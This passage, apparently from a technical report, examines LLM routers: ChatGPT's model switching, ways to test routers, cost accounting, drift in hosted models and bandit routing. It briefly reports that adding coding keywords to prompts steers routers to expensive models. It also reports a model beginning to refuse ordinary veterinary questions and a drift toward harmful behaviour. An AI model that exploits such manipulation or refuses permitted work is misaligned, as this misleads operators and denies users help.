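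Sending more requests to a reasoning model was also expensive. Suppose a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one. If the share of requests that get one rises from 1% to 7%, the average cost per request rises by about half, and on a free service the company pays the whole increase.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic switching for users on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said the change was "to maximize choice", although free users could already choose for themselves.

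There are three explanations for the change. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because people didn't want to wait minutes for an answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* called it a cost-saving measure that relied on many people not checking which model they were using. All three could be true. The first two are the same explanation if users showed their preference by leaving, and the change saves money whatever the motive.

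None of this shows whether the extra reasoning made free users' answers better. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare the two models' answers to the requests the router upgraded, and it has published no such comparison.

#### How ChatGPT selects models in late 2026

Paying users kept the router for another nine months, but it became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a "Configure" menu, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. In August, it began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick answers and deeper reasoning on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users would set the amount of reasoning with a slider, and that increasing it should no longer feel like changing models. On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro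 users, except for safety purposes.

As of early December 2026, the choice depends mainly on the following:

- **The plan.** Paying users get GPT-6 Sol or the newer GPT-6.2, which is still rolling out. Free and Go users get a smaller model called Luna. The release notes for October name GPT-6 Luna, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.
- **The user's setting.** Plus users can choose Instant, Medium or High, and those on dearer plans have further levels. Free users can press a "Think" button, which makes Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model.
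- **Usage limits.** On the $200 Pro plan, for example, someone who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium.

ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, still has automatic reasoning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can add reasoning while a user has Instant selected, and that this may use up the user's reasoning allowance. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls automatic reasoning.

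OpenAI's GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still reasoning and add more findings later, so a user can get both an immediate answer and a considered one.

OpenAI still controlled the balance after it ended the router. In January 2026, it shortened the default reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. The January change also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake. Until OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks, though the model's name hadn't changed.

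### Who sets the operating point

Cursor's customers pay for what they use, so they save money when the router picks a cheaper model. An administrator decides which modes a team can use and sets the default, and developers choose from those modes. Administrators and developers may disagree, since the employer pays the bill and the developer has to fix the code. Cursor still decides how each mode balances quality, cost and speed, and it changed that balance in both modes within weeks of the launch.

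ChatGPT's users pay a fixed fee or nothing, so OpenAI bears the cost of each extra minute of reasoning. In the earlier example, a free user who values a second at 0.001 would reasonably prefer the reasoning model, which scores 0.84 against the fast model's 0.795, because the user doesn't pay the 3 cents. An operator that also counts its own costs, with λ at 0.03, would just as reasonably choose the fast model.

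OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how often people return. In February 2026, it began testing advertisements for free and Go users in the United States, which gives it another reason to avoid delays that drive people away. Users benefit from speed too, and a minute is too long to wait for a simple fact. But they notice a delay immediately and may discover a wrong answer much later or never, so a company that tunes its product on daily use or satisfaction will tend to give speed too much weight.

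Manual controls let users make part of the decision, but few people use them. Before the router arrived, under 1% of free users' activity involved reasoning models, according to Altman's figures, so nearly everyone gets the default. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* doubts that a five-level slider will help people who ignored the old model menu. OpenAI replied that free users' new model was better than their previous one, which is a fair point but doesn't settle how much reasoning a free user's question should get.

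## Testing a router before and after release

Whoever sets a router's operating point needs to know what it delivers on requests the router hasn't seen. A thorough test has five steps.

| Step | What the operator does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out prompts | Tests the router on prompts that played no part in building it | A router that works only on familiar prompts |
| 2. Single models | Compares the router with the best single model and with each cheaper one | A router that does no better than a fixed choice |
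| 3. Random control | Gives each model the same share of prompts as the router did, but picks the prompts at random | A router that spends less without choosing well |
| 4. Shadow evaluation | Runs the router on copies of live requests | Test prompts that differ from real ones |
| 5. Live A/B test | Gives the router to a random group of users | Delays, retries and other effects on people |

The first three steps need only a score matrix and the router's choices, so they cost almost nothing once the matrix exists.

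### Held-out prompts

An operator needs separate prompts for training the router, choosing its settings and running the final test. If the operator tries 20 thresholds on the test prompts and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Near-duplicate prompts also have to go in the same set, so if 50 customers paste in the same error message, all 50 requests belong together.

It helps to set targets before seeing any results. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a 2026 test of the company's own routers, used 100 prompts for tuning and another 300 for testing. The test prompts covered chat, code, and reasoning problems with known answers. An AI judge compared each router's answers with those of the strongest of three Gemini models, and a 50% win rate meant neither was better.

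The targets were a win rate of at least 45% and a saving of at least 50%. One setting saved 58.2% and had a win rate of 46.8%, but LiteLLM did not count the win-rate target as met because the 95% interval for the win rate started at 44.0%.

### Comparison with single models

The best single model is the baseline for a router's quality. A router meant to save money also has to be worth its cost compared with using each cheaper model alone, as LiteLLM's results show.

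| Method | Win rate against the strongest model | Correct reasoning answers (out of 90) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model for everything | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Router based on meaning, higher-quality setting | 48.2% | 82 | $4.89 |
| Router based on meaning, cheaper setting | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Cheapest model for everything | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Router based on complexity, tuned | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
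| Router based on complexity, default | 39.8% | 76 | $2.05 |
| Random control | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

Both versions of the complexity router did worse than the cheapest model alone, which cost less than an eighth as much. They used rules to score each prompt on features such as code and words that suggest reasoning. As a result, they sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which was good enough for only half of those prompts but for 90% of the reasoning problems.

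They also sent most prompts to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and got only 63 reasoning problems right. Its price per token was well below the strongest model's, but it used far more tokens for reasoning. Operators should therefore compare measured costs instead of price lists.

### The random control

Sending requests to a cheaper model saves money even if the requests are chosen at random. Comparing a router with a random control that uses the same mix of models shows how much of the router's result comes from the cheaper mix and how much comes from choosing the right model for each request.

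The operator counts how many test prompts the router sent to each model, then assigns the same numbers to prompts at random. Averaged over many shuffles, the control's score is

Σₖ πₖȲₖ,

where πₖ is model k's route share, the fraction of requests it receives, and Ȳₖ is its average score.

Suppose a strong model scores 90% and costs 10 cents a request, while a weak one scores 70% and costs 1 cent. A router sends 40% of prompts to the strong model and scores 79%. Its seller could advertise 88% of the strong model's quality at a 54% saving. But the control, which sends a random 40% of prompts to the strong model, scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%, so the router's choices add only one point. If the router scored 85% with the same shares, its choices would add seven points.

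A router can beat this control and still do no better than using one model for everything. In the earlier five-prompt example, one router sends prompt 4 to B, prompt 1 to C and the rest to A. It scores 60% and its control scores 48%, but using A for every prompt also scores 60%.

LiteLLM's control assigned requests to models at random, in the same proportions as the tuned complexity router. That router's win rate was 2.3 points higher than the control's, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.8, so its choices may have been no better than random. At about the same cost, the router based on meaning beat the control by 7.7 points, with an interval from 3.8 to 11.5. LiteLLM concluded that routing by meaning added measurable value.

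The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the control sent most prompts to the poor middle model, as the complexity router did. A random mix of the strongest and cheapest models is a fairer comparison. Sending 40% of the prompts to the strongest model and the rest to the cheapest would have cost about $3.88, with an expected win rate of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 43.7 = 46.2%. The router's win rate was 46.8%. At its higher-quality setting, its win rate was 48.2%, against 46.9% for a mix of equal cost. Both leads are smaller than the margin of error on the router's win rate, so most of the 7.7 points probably came from avoiding the middle model.

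Commercial routers have done badly against this kind of mix. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* compared six of them, in 14 settings, with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same. On 800 prompts, the mix was more accurate in every setting. Its lead ranged from 1.0 point over vLLM's router to 10.5 points over one called Orca, and was larger than the margin of error in all but the 1.0-point case. Restricting the mix to models that each router could use did not change the overall result.

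Comparing a router with a mix of two well-chosen models tests both the router's choices and its pool of candidate models. If the router loses, the operator can then compare it with the control that sends each model the same share of requests as the router does. If the router beats that control, its choices are sound and the problem is probably the pool.

A router can also look efficient because it sends the strong model prompts with short answers, which cost less. In the same study, sending the strong model the 20% of prompts with the shortest expected answers cost 1.5% as much as sending it the hardest 20%, and the score was only 1.6 points lower. This saves money, but it leaves long, difficult problems to the weak model. Recalculating the results with each model's average cost per request removes the advantage of choosing prompts with short answers.

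### What "quality retained" leaves out

Companies often divide a router's score by the strongest model's score and call the result "quality retained". In another 2026 test, LiteLLM ran its complexity router, this time with Claude models, on 220 prompts from six public benchmarks. The router passed 202 (91.8%) and Claude Opus 5 passed 208 (94.5%). LiteLLM reported this as 97.1% of the quality at 40.4% lower cost.

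In the same results, failures rose by half, from 12 to 18, or from 5.5% to 8.2%. This ratio is more misleading when the strongest model is better. If that model scores 99% and the router 96%, the router retains 97% of the quality but fails four times as often.

The six-prompt gap is also small. The results for each benchmark imply that Opus alone passed at least seven prompts and the router alone passed at least one. If the two were equally good and disagreed on only eight prompts, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. A six-prompt gap would be even more likely if they disagreed on more prompts. The data are compatible with no loss of quality, but also with a true gap of 5 points, which would nearly double the failures.

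The saving is hard to interpret too. The router sent 70% of prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, whose per-token prices are 40% lower than Opus 5's. If Sonnet used as many tokens as Opus, sending it every prompt would save 40% without a router. LiteLLM reported neither that comparison nor a random control for this test.

The saving also depends on the mix of work. Twenty software tasks accounted for 55% of the Opus bill, and the router saved 21% on them. It saved 63% on the other 200 prompts.

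Cloudflare announced its router on September 30 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). According to InfoQ, the router's classifier scores each request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

In Cloudflare's benchmark, Auto Router scored ten points below Claude Opus 5.5 at a third of the cost, but random routing might do as well, depending on the cheaper models. Suppose one of them costs a tenth as much as Opus and has a success rate 13 points lower. Sending a random 26% of requests to Opus and the rest to that model would also cost a third as much as using Opus for every request, and the success rate would be only 9.6 points lower. A buyer would need the cheaper models' results on the same benchmark to know whether Auto Router does better than random routing.

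### RouterArena

Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a public leaderboard that tests every router on the same prompts. They took about 8,400 questions from 23 datasets, using the Dewey Decimal library classification to cover a wide range of subjects. They ran 42 models on every question and labelled a question hard if four or fewer got it right.

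RouterArena measures accuracy, cost, delay, how often a router picks the cheapest correct model, and whether it makes the same choice after small changes in wording. The main ranking combines accuracy A with a cost score C:

S = 1.1AC/(0.1A + C).

C is 0 for a router that costs $200 per 1,000 questions and 1 for a router that costs 0.44 cents per 1,000, and it falls by the same amount each time the cost doubles. Near the top of the ranking, doubling the cost lowers S about as much as losing one point of accuracy. An operator who weighs accuracy against cost differently would get a different ranking.

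In mid-2026, RouterArena ranked Sqwish first with a score of 75.27, based on 76.4% accuracy and a cost of 18 cents per 1,000 questions. OrcaRouter-Adaptive was second with 72.08, and Microsoft's Azure router was third. Mukherjee claims a score of 76.43 for A3M Router in *Open-Source A3M Router Tops RouterArena Benchmark*, but RouterArena's own mid-2026 list did not rank it first. First place changes often, and an earlier list had R2-Router first with 71.60.

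The leaderboard's formula can also compare a router with a single model. On RouterArena's questions, LiteLLM's router was 68.6% accurate and cost $2.15 per 1,000 questions, while Opus 5 was 78.5% accurate and cost $8.45. LiteLLM described this as 87.3% of the quality for 74.5% less money. Under RouterArena's formula, the router scores 64.9 and Opus 5 alone scores 68.2, so the saving doesn't make up for the lost accuracy. The accuracy gap of about ten points is too large to be due to chance, because the test has more than 8,000 questions.

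A router that sends every request to one model gets a perfect score for consistency, so the stability measure should be interpreted with care. Developers may also tune their routers to a public test. RouterArena rejects entries trained or tuned on its data, but operators get better protection by testing routers on their own private prompts.

### Shadow evaluation

A router that passes these tests may still receive live requests that differ from the test requests. In a shadow evaluation, the operator copies a sample of live requests to the router and hides its answers from users. LiteLLM's *A/B Testing* uses the term "A/B testing" for this kind of copying, but in an A/B test users see different versions.

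Lo's *Shadow Evaluations* describes a LiteLLM tool that runs the router in the background while a fixed model answers users. An AI judge compares the two answers without knowing which is which. After the router's release, the tool can swap the roles, so that the router answers users and the fixed model runs in the background. This avoids selective feedback for the sampled requests, because the operator also sees an answer from a model that the router didn't choose.

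Lo reports that on 143 turns from LiteLLM's own traffic, the router "matched or beat" the current model 88.1% of the time. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* shows that the router won 9.8% of the turns, the current model won 11.9%, and 78.3% were ties. By the same measure, the current model matched or beat the router 90.2% of the time. Only 31 turns had a winner, 17 for the current model and 14 for the router, so the test was too small to show which was better.

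A tie may also mean that the judge's verdicts were inconsistent. In the Gemini test, LiteLLM's judge gave contradictory verdicts on 32% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and LiteLLM counted those pairs as ties. Two answers can tie because both are bad. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes an option to have the judge grade each answer from 1 to 5, which distinguishes ties between good answers from ties between bad ones.

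Shadow evaluation requires the operator to pay for a second answer and a judge. It also can't show how a conversation would have continued after the hidden answer, because the user's next message responds to the answer they saw. For agents that send emails or change files, the hidden copy has to run in a sandbox so that those actions don't happen twice.

### Live A/B tests

Only a live test shows how people respond to the router. The operator randomly assigns some users to the router and the rest to the best single model, then compares completed tasks, corrections, repeated requests, waiting times and total cost. Cursor tests its router on live traffic for this reason. Assigning whole users is usually better than assigning single requests, because it keeps conversations intact and the measured cost then includes caching.

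Small increases in failures take many requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5.5% to 8.2%, an operator needs about 1,400 independent requests in each group. Requests from the same user tend to be alike, so the number needed in practice is higher. A cautious operator decides in advance what would stop the test and starts by using the router for a few percent of users. After release, the operator keeps a small group on the single model to check whether the router is still worth using.

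A live comparison also gives a better estimate of savings than a calculation of what another model would have cost. LiteLLM reports that its router handled 272,876 requests for $11,736, compared with an estimated $23,985 if the most expensive model had answered them all. Like Cursor's estimate for its early customers, this 51% saving depends on the choice of baseline. LiteLLM calculates savings against the most expensive model in the router's top tier, so adding a more expensive model to that tier would increase the reported saving even if the router never used it.

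### Cost per accepted result

A low price per request can be misleading if people have to repeat requests or fix the answers. Cost per accepted result includes that work:

(model calls + routing and checking + human correction) ÷ number of accepted results.

The cost of model calls includes retries. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability a, and attempts are independent, an accepted answer costs c/a on average. The real cost is often higher because a model that fails on a prompt is likely to fail on it again.

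LiteLLM tested two versions of its router on 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The first solved 14 tasks for $9.78, or 70 cents per solved task. The second solved 16 for $14.34, or 90 cents each. If a person has to finish the unsolved tasks at $20 each, the total for all 21 is $149.78 with the first version and $114.34 with the second. Opus 5 alone solved 16 for $19.74, which makes its total $119.74. The difference of two tasks could be luck, but the example shows how including the cost of human correction can reverse a ranking based on model costs alone.

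In LiteLLM's 220-prompt test, the router saved $7.10 per 1,000 requests compared with Opus but produced about 27 more failures. By the same calculation, it saves money overall only if each failure costs less than 26 cents to fix, which is 16 seconds of work for someone paid $60 an hour.

Users can miss mistakes, so an answer can count as "accepted" only if it passes a reliable check, such as a set of tests or a reviewer's approval. An operator without such a check can have experts review a random sample of accepted answers from each group.

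Testing also costs money, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, recommends including that cost when comparing a router with a single model. iCompaas' *Routing research* describes SaveRouter, a September 2026 method for evaluating a router by how many requests it must handle before its savings cover the cost of collecting scores. An operator who spent $1,200 on a score matrix and saved $7.10 per 1,000 requests would break even after about 169,000 requests, not counting the cost of paying people to correct answers.

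## When the scores are out of date

A router that passes every test at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it, because it relies on old scores. Four things can change after an operator collects the scores: the model that a name refers to, the models in the pool, their prices and speeds, and the requests that users send.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers on September 22, 2026. Three days later, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company fixed a bug that had weakened both models' image understanding. OpenAI kept the model names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A router built on scores from those three days would underrate both models on image tasks until someone retested them.

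The pool can change just as quickly. Between September 3 and October 26, 2026, OpenAI released five general-purpose models to developers. It will also shut down two older models, GPT-5 and o3, on December 11, 2026. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it is giving only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027.

Price changes are easier to handle. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A cut like that can change which model a router should pick, but a router with a separate predictor and selector needs only the new price to adjust. Speed can change too. On the same day, OpenAI introduced a Fast mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

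Changes in users' requests are harder to date because they often build up gradually or follow a product change. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI let agents built with its Agents API operate a web browser. A product that adopted this feature would start sending a new kind of task, and scores on written questions would be a poor guide to which model does it best. Amazon's router did little better than chance on test sets unlike its training data.

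Rewording alone seems less harmful. In *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval*, Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru (2026) used a language model to rewrite 3,000 prompts from each of three benchmarks in the short, informal style of real users. The routers' best scores changed by at most 2 points.

### How often hosted models change

An endpoint is the address where a provider serves a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 readings and counted only shifts far outside the usual range.

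They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a pool of eight models would have about seven changes a year. But the risk was uneven. Open-weight models, which many companies can host, had 34 of the 37 changes, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two providers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

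*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only its answers. The method uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can shift the balance between them. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. Together AI's changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Hourly checks by this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

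Both methods detect that something changed, but they don't show whether answers got worse. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens to text. The methods also depend on what the provider makes available. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns no token probabilities and doesn't let customers set the temperature, which rules out the first method and makes the second harder to use.

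*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to moral dilemmas changed between June and August 2026, under the same model ID. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. With reasoning off, the order of the answer options had roughly half as much effect in August as in June, while another bias stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary cases. The researchers could not identify the cause. A change like this can alter a model's quality, cost and speed at once, and an operator who tracks a single score might miss it.

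*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Providers can miss faults in their own systems too. Chauvin and colleagues report that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

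### Why a dashboard may miss the change

Suppose a router sends one type of task, which makes up 20% of a product's traffic, to model A because A scored 85% on it and model B scored 80%. An update then lowers A's score to 78%, which lowers the product's overall score by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points. If the operator grades 1,000 requests a week and about 80% succeed, the difference between two weeks' scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a fall of 1.4 points looks like noise.

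A router that uses stored scores still lists A at 85%, so it keeps choosing A even though B is now 2 points better. Switching to B would recover only 0.4 of the 1.4 points lost. Recovering the rest would require a model better than both.

The fall is easier to spot in A's own results. About 200 of each week's graded requests went to A, so a 7-point fall from one week to the next is about 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the two weeks before the update with the two weeks after raises that to about 2.6. Operators should therefore chart the results for each model and task type as well as for the whole product.

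### Selective feedback and exploration

A router that keeps learning from live results would detect A's decline, because it gets a result for every request it sends to A, but it would not detect an improvement in B. Suppose A stays at 85% and an update raises B from 80% to 90%. The router sends B none of these requests, so its estimate for B stays at 80% and B stays unused. Similarly, a model that loses its traffic because of a temporary fault may never get it back.

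The remedy is exploration: sending a small random share of requests to other models. Suppose the product handles 100,000 requests of this type a month and the operator sends 2% of them to B. While B is 5 points worse than A, those 2,000 requests cause about 100 extra failures a month. Once B improves to 90%, about 144 graded results are typically enough to put it two standard errors ahead of A. Collecting them takes a little over two days if the operator can grade every result. Moving the remaining requests to B then prevents about 4,900 failures a month.

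Exploration works less well for small operators. With 3,000 requests a month, a 2% share would take more than two months to supply the same 144 results, so retesting the models on saved prompts makes more sense. Exploration also gives some users in the random share worse answers. An operator should exclude requests where a mistake could do serious harm and use shadow evaluation for those.

### Bandit algorithms

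A fixed share explores too much when the results are already clear and too little when they aren't. Bandit algorithms deal with this problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler facing several machines has to divide the plays between trying them all and using the one that has paid best so far. A contextual bandit also takes account of information about each request, such as its embedding. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists three classic algorithms:

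- **Epsilon-greedy** picks a model at random for a small share of requests and uses the one with the best record for the rest.
- **LinUCB** predicts each model's score with a linear formula and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose A has a prediction of 0.85 and a bonus of 0.01, while B has 0.80 and 0.08. B's total is higher, so B gets the request. As B's results come in, its bonus shrinks. If its prediction stays at 0.80, A soon gets the requests again.
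- **Thompson sampling** keeps a range of plausible scores for each model, draws one at random from each range, and picks the model with the highest draw. A model with a wide range sometimes draws a high score, so it still gets some requests.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) adapts LinUCB for models that change. The router gradually discounts old results, so a result has 37% of its original weight after 333 more requests and 5% after 1,000. The router also increases the bonus of a model it hasn't used for a while.

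In one test, a router chose among Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had average scores of 0.793, 0.923 and 0.932. After 608 requests, Mistral's score dropped to 0.75 while its price stayed the same. With a moderate budget, the router cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%. Mistral's score returned to normal for the last 608 requests, but its share rose only to 54%. The router's average score in that stage was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the drop.

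The router responded only partly. While Mistral was at 0.75, the router still sent it half the requests, even though Mistral was worse on average than Llama and cost about 18 times as much.

Discounting old results can also increase spending, because the router becomes less certain about expensive models and tries them again. ParetoBandit counters this by increasing the penalty for cost whenever recent spending exceeds the budget. In a test with changing prices, a version without this control spent up to 5.5 times its budget.

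These tests replayed saved scores, so the router got a grade for every answer. In a live product, many answers never get a grade, and some grades arrive late. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, considered an operator who can grade only m of T requests. With K models, and d numbers to describe each prompt, their method's total regret grows no faster than

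dT√(K/m),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Halving this limit takes four times as many graded results. If the operator could see every model's result on the graded requests, the limit would be dT/√m. With nine models, seeing only the chosen model's result therefore makes the limit three times as high.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) estimates how the models that weren't chosen would have scored. This could reduce the need for exploration, but estimates based on old data can also go out of date. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) shows that when each new batch of models can include a new best model, any routing method will lose some quality while finding it.

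*OrcaRouter* (2026) trains a router on complete results for every model. An operator can then freeze the router or let it keep learning from live requests. A frozen router is easier to test and audit, but it stays up to date only if someone retests the models.

### Adding a new model

A new model has no scores, and some routers need retraining before they can use it. Moslem and Kelleher give EmbedLLM as an example. For a router that looks up similar past prompts, the operator only has to run the new model on the stored prompts and add its scores as a column in the score matrix.

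ContextualRouter builds on this idea. Varangot-Reille and colleagues introduced it in the same 2026 paper as the rewriting test. For each request, the router finds the most similar stored prompts, usually 40. A small neural network then predicts each model's score from that model's results on those prompts, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The network works with any number of models, so adding one requires no retraining.

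In one test, the researchers set up the router with half of the candidate models and added the rest later. The router did as well with 53 stored prompts as with 535. A plain average over the 40 nearest prompts, which requires no neural network training, also did as well with 53 as with 535. On two of five benchmarks, neither method matched the quality of the best single model at any level of spending.

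Testing a new model on 53 prompts is not always enough. If the router uses 40 of the 53 stored prompts for each prediction, any two requests share at least 27 of them, so a model's predicted score is much the same for every request. A test of that size can show whether a new model is good overall, but it gives little information about which tasks the model does best. Even the overall score would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points for a model that is right 80% of the time.

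Operators should therefore add a new model in stages. In the earlier example of 5,000 prompts at 3 cents an answer, testing the model on every prompt would cost $150. A first test on 100 prompts from all the main task types costs $3 and can rule out a poor model. The operator can then run more prompts on the task types where the model is close to the leader or much cheaper, and finally give it a small share of live traffic. Operators need to add models regularly. Cursor, for example, added Opus 5 within weeks of launching its router.

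ParetoBandit automates the last stage. It sends the new model 20 requests and then treats that model like the others. In Taberner-Miller's simulation, the router adopted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a good and inexpensive model, within about 142 requests in all 80 runs. It rejected a cheap but poor model every time.

### Version pinning

Version pinning means requesting a fixed version of a model instead of a name that moves to the latest version. A name doesn't always show whether it is fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, but claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. OpenAI's chat-latest points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it in June, August and October 2026. With open-weight models, an operator also needs to pin the host, because one company may redirect a name to a different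 model while others keep the original.

Pinning a model version doesn't prevent every change in its behaviour. Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed but warns that changes to the systems around it, such as safety classifiers, can cause "minor differences" in behaviour. The changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6 happened under a pinned ID. Operators still have to monitor pinned versions and replace them when providers shut them down.

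### When to retest

An operator can save money by matching each retest to what has changed.

| Trigger | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider announces an update or a fix | Retest that model on the affected task types |
| Monitoring detects a change in a model's output | Retest that model on a sample of every task type |
| A model's live results on one task type fall by more than their usual variation | Retest it and the runner-up on that task type |
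| A new model comes out, or a provider announces a shutdown | Test the new model or the replacement in stages |
| A price or speed changes | Update the decision rule with the new price or measured waiting time; existing grades still apply |
| More requests than usual are unlike any stored prompt | Label new prompts and test every model on them |

Some models change their answers to repeated prompts more often than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time when identical prompts were repeated two to four weeks apart. A GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time, even with just days between runs. An alert set to trigger when 5% of answers change would suit the Claude models but would trigger constantly for the GPT model. Running the same prompts twice on the same day gives a baseline for each model.

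Most retests can reuse the old prompts and answer keys, so the main cost is generating new answers. New kinds of request also need new labels. Select-LLM, the method for choosing which prompts to label, could reduce the number needed. Durmazkeser and colleagues found that it identified a near-best model with up to 85% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

A small retest on a fixed date can catch changes that set off none of these triggers. Running 200 prompts on eight models at 3 cents an answer costs $48, which the company in the earlier example could afford every month, since it saves $600 a month by routing. A retest of that size would usually detect a drop of more than about 6 points in a model's overall score, but it could miss a smaller drop or one limited to a single task type.

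## When the scores measure too little

Retesting shows how well each model does now, but only on the kinds of prompt in the test. Most score matrices record whether each model correctly answered short, self-contained questions. A live request may depend on an earlier conversation, and its answer may affect later steps in a task or do serious harm if it is wrong.

### Subject instead of difficulty

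If the mathematics questions in a router's training data are hard and the writing tasks are easy, the router can do well just by recognising mathematics. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested for this with prompts that a weak model should handle as well as a strong one. The prompts included 540 easy problems from the coding site LeetCode, 50 even simpler coding tasks and 50 single-operation arithmetic problems. A router that recognised difficulty would send nearly all of these to the weak model. The table shows the share that each router sent to the strong model.

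| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Single-step sums | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93.8% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65.3% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 79.5% |
| Random choice | 57% | 51% | 50% | 48.9% |

The matrix factorisation router sent every sum to GPT-4o, but only 20% of a set of writing prompts. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to writing, science and role-play prompts that had gone to the weak model changed the route 98% of the time on average. A user could exploit this to get the expensive model for any request.

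Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the strong model's share of mathematics questions from 100% to zero, and also moved role-play prompts to the weak model. Amazon's routers handled simple code better, but they still sent most of the arithmetic questions to the stronger model. The routers used different thresholds and pairs of models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The models are also old.

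Newer commercial routers have a similar weakness. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* defines a prompt's difficulty as the share of 26 models that fail it, and measures whether harder prompts go to more capable models. The measure, called gamma, is 1 if they always do and 0 if there is no relationship. None of the 14 router settings scored above 0.20. When two prompts go to different models, a gamma of 0.20 means the harder prompt goes to the more capable model only 60% of the time. Among prompts from the same benchmark, average gamma ranged from −0.12 to 0.21, and for most settings it was indistinguishable from zero.

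Other routers' choices also seem to contain little information about individual prompts. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues found that leading routers could disagree on up to 70% of prompts and still have accuracies typically within 0.3 to 0.6 points of each other. Each router gained about as many correct answers from the disagreements as it lost.

The usual way of scoring routers gives them little reason to recognise the hardest prompts. Suppose a model with ability θ answers a prompt of difficulty d correctly with probability

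1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)).

For a strong model with an ability of 2 and a weak one with an ability of 0, the results are:

| Difficulty | Strong model | Weak model | Gain from using the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 1 (medium) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
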